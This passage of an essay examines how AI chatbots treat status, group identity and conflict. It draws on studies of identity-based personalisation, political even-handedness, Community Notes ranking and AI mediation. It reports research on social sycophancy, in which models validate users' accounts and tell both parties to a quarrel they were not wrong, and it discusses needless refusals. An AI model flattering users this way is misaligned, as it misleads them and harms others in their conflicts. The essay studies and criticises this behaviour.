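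In later work, Anderson distinguishes hierarchies of command, esteem and standing. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions and other people give more weight to the interests of those at the top when making decisions. A system that gives Ana a weight of 1.3 and Ben a weight of 0.8 creates such a hierarchy, even if all three people are equally polite to each other. Equal weights are therefore part of treating people as equals, and designers can't base the weights on how strongly people desire status.

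Many harmless pleasures depend on doing better than someone else. Chess players want to beat their opponents, and Harsanyi mentions the satisfaction of seeing one's favourite team win. An assistant should not refuse to coach a chess player just because somebody has to lose. The opponents have agreed to play, the loser keeps every right they had before, and each side can have its own coach. A coach may want one side to win, but a referee should give no weight to either side's wish to win. Similarly, a job applicant's AI assistant can help them compete under fair rules, but the system that decides who gets the job should not count how much each applicant would enjoy beating the others.

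Harder cases arise when equality takes away a position that people are used to. A manager whose staff once stood up when he entered may feel humiliated when they stop. His distress is real, and on Ng's view it counts as a loss of welfare. On Anderson's view, he has lost something he was never entitled to. A system could consider his distress when deciding how to make the change, for example by explaining it to him beforehand, without counting it as a reason to keep the custom. This compromise requires first deciding which kinds of deference people are entitled to, and people have disagreed about that in every hierarchy that reformers have tried to abolish.

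### Following norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this search for the right preferences starts in the wrong place. They argue that most alignment methods wrongly treat preferences as asocial, meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. Sometimes the dependence is merely practical, as when someone follows a custom because it is convenient. In other cases it is part of the preference itself, as with a parent's wish for a child's well-being or a feminist's wish to uphold equality.

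This is a fair criticism of current reward models. It is less convincing against preference-based alignment in general, because preferences as Russell defines them cover complete futures, and Charness and Rabin's formula gives weight to other people's payoffs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions can include other people's utilities, but consider this only a partial solution. Oppressive norms can also shape preferences. If a woman has learned to put her brothers first, an accurate model of her preferences would include that deference, but it couldn't show whether a system should act on it.

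They propose instead treating preferences as evidence about people's values and aligning each system with norms that suit its role. They point out that reward models already depend on such norms to some extent. Annotators who choose the less harmful of two answers are judging how well the answers meet a standard, not reporting which one they would enjoy. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is that of a good assistant, who respects the client's values and those of other people. If a client wants to hurt someone out of anger, a good assistant might talk the client out of it, and might refuse to do the harm directly.

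Whether a system should count a preference can depend on the system's role, so no single list of admissible preferences would suit every system. Ana's career assistant can take her concern for rank into account because its job is to help her choose. A payroll system should ignore that concern because its job is to pay people fairly.

When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its norms. This is a form of contractualism, the view that moral rules get their authority from an agreement among those who must live under them. It allows procedures other than adding up votes. In one of their examples, a rule might give copyright holders a veto over a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, even though most users say they would enjoy it. They also warn that if most annotators are insensitive to a form of discrimination, a system trained on the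 majority's judgements will almost certainly cause harm. Developers could instead choose annotators from among those most directly affected, who tend to know more about the harm.

In the earlier example of the demeaning joke, this would mean asking the forty members of the minority and ignoring the sixty who found it slightly entertaining. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention giving all the weight to the person who dislikes an answer most. That would protect the forty too, but it would give the same power to someone who bitterly resents any answer that treats the minority as equals. A veto therefore needs a test of which objections are reasonable. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on whom they draw, would ask whether people could reasonably reject the principle behind the answer. It seems reasonable to reject a principle because it treats your group as inferior, but not because it treats another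 group as your equal. Contractualists thus draw much the same distinction as Anderson.

### Who negotiates?

Negotiation can also go wrong when one side has less to lose. Suppose two groups are negotiating the rules for a shared system that would bring them total benefits worth 100. If they fail to agree, the dominant group can build its own system and get 40, while the other group gets 10. An agreement would create another 50. If they split this gain equally, the dominant group ends up with 65 and the other with 35. Neither group has lied or made threats, and both are better off than without a deal. The gap between them comes entirely from what each could get without one. If the dominant group could also get only 10 on its own, they would get 50 each.

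Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are aware of this problem. They say mutual benefit may be enough if the parties bargain from a fair starting position, but they lean towards a stricter standard, under which the system's goals must be justified to each person on grounds that none can reasonably reject. Real negotiations rarely meet either condition. AI developers own the models, write the first draft of the rules and can release a product without waiting for agreement.

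Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives reasons to expect that dominant groups would often prevail. She cites work on AI-assisted deliberation in which well-resourced groups could dominate, and warns that participation may deepen inequality between people who have the time and support to take part and people who don't. She also describes a study by Bergman and colleagues, who asked members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States what rules an AI system should follow, and got rules that differed from the developers' own. Most participants wanted a chatbot to give helpful answers that showed some understanding of their situation, rather than to confirm or contest their beliefs. Developers would probably not have learned this from a negotiation that those participants lacked the time or support to join.

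Even well-meaning negotiators have to decide what counts as a group. In Li's health care example, nurses may put more emphasis on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment. If the hospital asks "medical staff" to send one representative, the nurses' norms may be left out from the start. If it gives every group its own seat, people who belong to several groups or to none may have no clear representative. Li recommends that organisers give people the support they need to take part. This would help with time and money but would not settle who gets a seat.

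If the parties fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to, or that each side could run its own system when this does little harm to others. Separate systems work well for choosing music but not for positional goods, as the wasted effort of Ana's and Ben's assistants showed. Hypothetical agreement avoids that waste, but somebody has to predict what the parties would accept. If a language model makes the prediction, it may rely on a flattened picture of each group, and the people it misrepresents will not be there to correct it.

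Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that adding up everyone's preferences is even more open to capture, since a few people would have to decide how to weigh and compare them all. People can also agree more easily on a rule such as "don't demean anyone" than on a scale that ranks every possible outcome. Both points are persuasive, but a group can negotiate rules only if the others already accept its members as parties whose objections matter. That much equality can't itself be negotiated, because a group that had to bargain for it would begin the negotiation without it.

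## How can a system respect group identity and standing without deepening group conflict?

A chatbot that follows a rule such as "don't demean anyone" must still decide whether to use what it knows about a person's background, how to disagree with someone who feels slighted, and how to answer two groups that want opposite things. Researchers have tested ways to handle each of these decisions and to help the groups agree with each other.

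### Using a person's identity in an answer

Suppose an American student asks a chatbot which universities she should apply to. If she says that she is Black, the chatbot may suggest historically Black colleges and universities, which were founded to educate Black Americans, and she may welcome the suggestion. But if she mentions only that she volunteers for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, the chatbot would have to guess both her race and whether she wants it considered before making the same suggestion.

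Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent seven chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on universities, or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, while others mentioned an interest associated with a racial group or used a dialect. The researchers then looked up what share of people at each recommended place were of the user's race. Stating a race changed the recommendations a great deal. Mentioning an associated interest had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect alone had a minimal effect that was only sometimes statistically significant.

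The researchers also had the user ask whether race had influenced the advice. When OpenAI's GPT-4o told Black users that it had, the recommended neighbourhoods were on average 35.6 percent Black. When it didn't acknowledge an influence, they were 15.9 percent Black, compared with 12.5 percent for users who had revealed nothing about their identity. The gap between those last two figures is small, but all seven chatbots showed some influence that they didn't acknowledge. A chatbot writes its explanation after giving the advice, as one more plausible answer, so users can't rely on it to find out whether the chatbot has guessed their race.

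Ignoring identity can also disadvantage some users. White students got nearly the same recommendations whether or not they stated their race, while recommendations for other students changed when they stated theirs. A student who reveals nothing therefore gets advice that fits white students best, and other students have to disclose more to get advice that fits them equally well.

Stating a race could also narrow the advice or bring in stereotypes. One of Meta's Llama models recommended neighbourhoods to Black users that housed only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents, while those recommended by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro housed more than half. Chatbots told Asian students about science and technology programmes, and Black students about agricultural ones.

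A name is a weaker cue to group identity than a stated race. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers replayed the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations while changing the user's stored name. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to people a system ranks for a job or a loan. In one example, a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT assumed education more often for women's names and engineering more often for men's, it would reinforce a stereotype, even though no single user could notice the difference.

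Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality between names associated with different genders or races. A language model that compared pairs of answers found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs overall. The rate was higher for story writing, at above 2 percent for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and below 1 percent for the others. Training on human preferences seems to have reduced the biases, which were roughly 3 to 12 times larger beforehand.

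The two studies' results are compatible because they measured different things. OpenAI's researchers varied only a name and counted differences that looked harmful, while Kantharuban and colleagues varied much stronger cues and counted any shift in what the model recommended. Changing only the name also can't reveal bias triggered by how people write or what they ask about. OpenAI's low rates for race are less certain because the language model's judgements matched people's less well for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier.

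A later study, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), examined both models' answers and their internal representations of users. The models inferred demographic attributes from stereotypical cues, and for some groups the inference persisted after the user stated a different identity. Adjusting the internal representation towards the stated identity largely corrected this. This requires access to the model's internals, which users and most outside researchers don't have.

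A user's own statements should therefore override a system's guesses. Even a strong cue can be a poor guide to an individual. Suppose a tenth of users belong to a group, and 30 percent of them mention a certain charity, compared with 5 percent of other users. Someone who mentions the charity is four times as likely as the average user to belong to the group, but the chance is still only 40 percent.

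A stated identity isn't always relevant. A student who mentioned her race last month while discussing her family's history has not asked for it to affect today's advice about chemistry courses. When her background might matter, a chatbot can ask whether she wants it taken into account. It can also offer every student with similar grades and interests a wider range of universities and explain what each is known for. Asking takes time, and people the default doesn't suit will have to answer more of these questions, but it lets them decide whether their background should affect the advice.

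### Protecting a person's standing

People can also lose standing in a conversation without any mention of their group. In 1955 the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the value people get from the image of themselves they present to others. Later writers distinguished positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. Contradicting someone threatens their positive face, and giving them orders threatens their negative face. Everyone in a conversation can keep face at once, so wanting to keep it is closer to claiming equality than superiority.

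*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's face too much. Earlier research had mostly tested whether a chatbot agrees with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. But a chatbot can also flatter someone by accepting their account of a quarrel, which can't be checked in a reference book. The researchers compared how 11 language models and people answered 3,027 requests for advice.

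| What the answer did | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Hedged instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

The human answers came largely from forum users and advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend, so we shouldn't treat those answers as the ideal. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the community had sided with the writer. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other person's side. In 48 percent of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. No consistent moral view explains that pattern, though some rewritten stories may have made the wrongdoer look better than the facts justified. Two colleagues who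 have fallen out could consult the same chatbot and both come away more confident that they were right.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how such answers affect people in a conflict. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise, repair the situation or change their behaviour.

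In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where a forum had judged them at fault, and read a single reply. The effects were larger. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75 percent of their letters to the other person after a disapproving reply, and in 50 percent after an endorsing one.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise. A neutral condition was hard to create because participants often took neutral replies as approval. All the participants were American, and most of the evidence concerns what they intended to do. Even so, Cheng and colleagues identify a plausible mechanism: endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

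Participants rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on users' ratings will therefore tend to make it more flattering, and those ratings don't include any from the other party to the quarrel.

Warning people about a chatbot's flattery doesn't seem to be enough to stop it from influencing them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people a flattering chatbot and showed some of them a banner saying it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, by 0.18 standard deviations on one measure. It did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, although the study can't rule out a small benefit.

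### How to disagree respectfully

Flattery comes more from what an answer endorses than from its tone. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately and found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends. A developer can therefore change an answer's judgement while keeping its tone warm. Politeness may help, since *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people were more likely to take polite advice.

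The two are still easy to confuse in practice. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) found this in *FIGS* when they scored each one separately. One score measures whether a chatbot gives way to a user without good reason or praises the user too much. The other measures whether it acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and respects the user's choices. A simulated user sends five messages, gradually applying pressure, and another language model scores the conversation.

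In their main example, a team lead is frustrated with a colleague who missed a deadline. She suspects he did it on purpose and wants a chatbot to draft a complaint for her to review. The chatbot should acknowledge her frustration in a sentence and say that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. It should then draft a complaint about the delay and its consequences, and leave her to decide whether to send it. Its view of the evidence shouldn't change if she replies that she needs it to take her side, but it should change if she produces a verified message in which the colleague admits sabotage.

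The researchers tested eight current models with two sets of instructions, and four of those models with a third set. The table shows how often two of the four failed.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold or dismissive | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
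| Be accurate and acknowledge the user | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Telling a model to put accuracy first reduced flattery sharply, but the model often stopped responding to the person. Asking it to be accurate and also respond to the person kept most of the reduction and avoided that problem. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned these combined instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. Because they also chose difficult scenarios, the failure rates overstate how often these models fail in everyday use. But 94 percent of the failures to resist flattery came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed most of them.

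### Treating opposed groups alike

A chatbot that is fair to each user can still favour one side in politics. Two developers published tests for this in late 2025. For *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair ask for the same thing from opposite sides. One might ask for an essay arguing that Democrats have the better health policy, and the other for the same essay about Republicans. A language model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough, engaged and well argued. It also checks for refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views.

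Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic wrote the requests and used its own model as the main judge, so small differences between companies mean little. All of these models now have successors.

OpenAI, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), scored single answers instead of pairs. It wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scored each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The models stayed close to neutral on mildly worded questions and showed more bias on emotionally charged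 ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, but that figure depends heavily on how few conversations are about politics.

Symmetrical answers can still be bad for relations between groups. A chatbot that writes equally furious attacks on Republicans for Democrats and on Democrats for Republicans can pass a test that compares paired answers. It would be flattering both sides, like the models that told each person in a quarrel that they had done nothing wrong. OpenAI's test should catch some of this, because it penalises amplifying a user's viewpoint. Anthropic's check for opposing views may catch some too. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in only 46 percent of its answers on that check, although someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want a rebuttal in it.

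Equal treatment can also produce a false balance. If one side's claim about a vaccine is true and the other's is false, writing an equally confident essay for each misleads people who read the false one. A fair chatbot applies the same standard of evidence to both claims and reaches different conclusions. People's circumstances can also justify different responses. Refugees may have much more to lose than bankers from a joke that repeats a stereotype, because officials and landlords may believe it. Designers who take this into account can no longer test for fairness just by checking that each group is treated the same. They must defend each exception, and the groups concerned will often dispute it.

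Both tests also centre on the main division in American politics. A model can treat Democrats and Republicans equally and still demean a small religious group that neither party defends. Developers can extend the method by swapping other pairs of labels, such as two castes, professions or football clubs, but only for divisions they know about.

The right behaviour depends on where the chatbot is used. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that people judge behaviour by the standards of the setting, and that something suitable for a comedy writer's assistant may not suit a customer service agent. Similarly, a party's campaign assistant need not write speeches for the party's opponents, but a public library's assistant should help supporters of either party equally well.

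### Ranking by agreement across a divide

Bridging algorithms select material that people on different sides approve of, whereas even-handed answers treat each side separately and engagement ranking promotes whatever gets a reaction. The best-known bridging algorithm runs Community Notes, a feature of X that lets volunteers write notes correcting or explaining other people's posts. Volunteers also rate one another's notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

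The published algorithm predicts the rating that a volunteer u will give a note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The number μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously the volunteer rates, f_u is the volunteer's viewpoint, and f_n is the note's slant. If the viewpoint and the slant have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. A note generally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear.

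The algorithm finds the viewpoint numbers that best fit all the ratings, so people who tend to rate notes alike get similar numbers. It does this without any labels for who is liberal or conservative.

Suppose 90 volunteers have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. In the first group, 95 percent like Note A, compared with 5 percent in the second. Note B is liked by 80 percent of each group.

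| | Approval among all 100 | Slant (f_n) | Appeal regardless of viewpoint (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 86% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |

A simple majority vote would put note A first. The algorithm attributes most of A's support to its slant and displays only B, although the first camp is nine times as large. The real algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises i_n more heavily than the viewpoints and slants, so it credits a note with general appeal only when a shared viewpoint can't explain the ratings. The table omits this penalty, which would lower both values of i_n somewhat.

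The notes seem to work on the posts they correct. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) that a post got 46 percent fewer reposts after a note appeared than it would have otherwise. The effect over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most sharing happens before the volunteers have agreed. Most proposed notes never appear. A true and useful note will stay hidden if one camp refuses to accept it, which is most likely on divisive topics.

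Bridging also protects only the groups on either side of the division the algorithm has found. If both political camps look down on the same small minority, a note that insults it can win approval from both and rank as common ground. The two camps can also agree about a note without feeling goodwill toward each other, and the evidence on reposts can't establish whether they dislike each other any less.

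### An AI mediator

Bridging selects from what people have already written, but a language model can write something new for them to agree on. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study of 5,734 people in Britain. They called their system the Habermas Machine.

A small group, typically of five, considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member privately wrote an opinion. One language model then drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting method that favours a statement that beats every other one head-to-head. Members wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system repeated the process to produce a revised version.

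Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements included points from dissenting members while keeping to the majority's position. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

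The human mediators were ordinary participants offered a bonus for doing well, so the system has not been shown to outperform a professional. A professional would also check facts and keep the discussion on topic, which the system doesn't do. Participants communicated only in writing, which may prevent insults but gives them little chance to get to know one another. The system can also wrongly predict how a person would rank a statement, though here the person was present to object, unlike in a simulated negotiation.

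Leibo and colleagues, most of whom also work at Google DeepMind, make a more basic objection. They cite Tessler's study when describing the view that disagreement is ultimately a misunderstanding and that a shared objective can be discovered, and they reject that view. In their view, argument cannot settle some conflicts, and societies hold together through laws, customs, elections and other ways of resolving conflict. Looking for one objective for everybody may lead one group to impose its values on the rest.

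This is a good reason not to treat a group statement as what everyone wants, but a weaker reason not to use a mediator, because a statement can also record where people still differ. If residents are divided over a new mosque, a mediator might get them to agree on parking and building height. But the mediator should not present a compromise on whether Muslims may worship there as common ground, because Muslims would be bargaining for a right that the other residents already have.

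In a follow-up, *Supernotes* (2024), De, Bakker and colleagues combined the mediator's approach with Community Notes. They had a language model merge existing notes on a post into new candidates, then chose the one that a simulated jury of diverse raters was most likely to find helpful. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note 75 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023), people on opposite sides of the American gun control debate chatted online while a language model suggested more considerate ways to phrase a message, which the sender could ignore. The other person found the conversation better and became more willing to accept that opponents should have their say, but neither side's opinion on guns changed. Better conversations and more tolerance may be more realistic goals than a shared statement for groups that will go on disagreeing.

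### A request to outshine a rival

For example, suppose Ana and Ben will each present a sales forecast to the directors on Thursday, and the directors will soon choose one of them as team leader. Ana tells an AI assistant that Ben shows off in every meeting, and that she wants to outshine him and make him look like an amateur. She adds that his last forecast contained a mistake.

| | Ana | Ben | The directors |
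|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets no help and feels accused | Loses nothing | See a weaker forecast from Ana |
| Plain compliance | Gets a sharper attack and may look petty | Loses respect over one old mistake | Hear more about the quarrel than about sales |
| Help with her work | Gets a better forecast and a rehearsal | May come second, but on the merits | Can compare two good forecasts |

A refusal would treat a common wish as shameful. Most of what Ana wants is legitimate, since the directors have invited both candidates to compete. She would also be at a disadvantage if Ben's assistant helped him, and she could easily find another system that would do whatever she asked. The refusal would resemble the cold answers that Pulipaka and colleagues observed, in which a model follows its principles but ignores the person.

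If the system simply complied, it might write a slide about Ben's mistake and a few questions designed to embarrass him. Ana would probably rate this answer highly, but it relies on her description of Ben without hearing from him. Cheng and colleagues found the same fault when a user asks how to approach a "difficult coworker" and a model's answer presupposes that the coworker is difficult. The answer about Ben also uses one error to suggest that he is incompetent.

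The third answer could begin by acknowledging that it is frustrating to feel overshadowed just before an important decision. It could then ask what the directors care about, test the assumptions in Ana's forecast, cut her slides to the ones that matter and rehearse the hardest questions with her. If her colleagues tend to overlook her work, it could help her describe her contribution accurately. It should say plainly that the assistant won't help her humiliate Ben and that an attack could hurt her own chances, then return to preparing her presentation. Hiding this point among compliments would spare her embarrassment but harm her interests.

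If Ben's mistake in the old figures still affects Thursday's decision, the directors should know, and Ana can tell Ben beforehand or raise the matter in neutral terms. If he corrected the figures months ago, mentioning them would only lower his standing. The assistant can ask whether the information would be worth giving if someone other than a rival had made the mistake.

Only one of them can be team leader, so Ben may still lose the promotion because of this help. If both have assistants, some of the effort will cancel out, as it did when they applied for the same job. But a better forecast helps the firm whoever wins, whereas two campaigns of ridicule would leave everyone worse off.

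The assistant can't tell from one message whether Ana is envious, malicious or just tired of interruptions, but it doesn't need to know that to help with a forecast. It can ask what would make Thursday a success. If she wants the directors to listen to her, a fixed speaking slot for each presenter might be enough, and Ben would lose nothing.

If she then insists that Ben deserves it but offers no new facts, the assistant should hold its position. If she produces emails showing that he presented her work as his own, her complaint is about an injustice, and the assistant should help her document it and take it to a manager. If she says that people from Ben's university are all like that, the assistant can keep helping with the slides without agreeing, and point out that she has described one person's behaviour.

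If the firm provides one assistant for all its staff and Ben asks it for help an hour later, the assistant should help him as well as it helped Ana, without revealing her plans to him.
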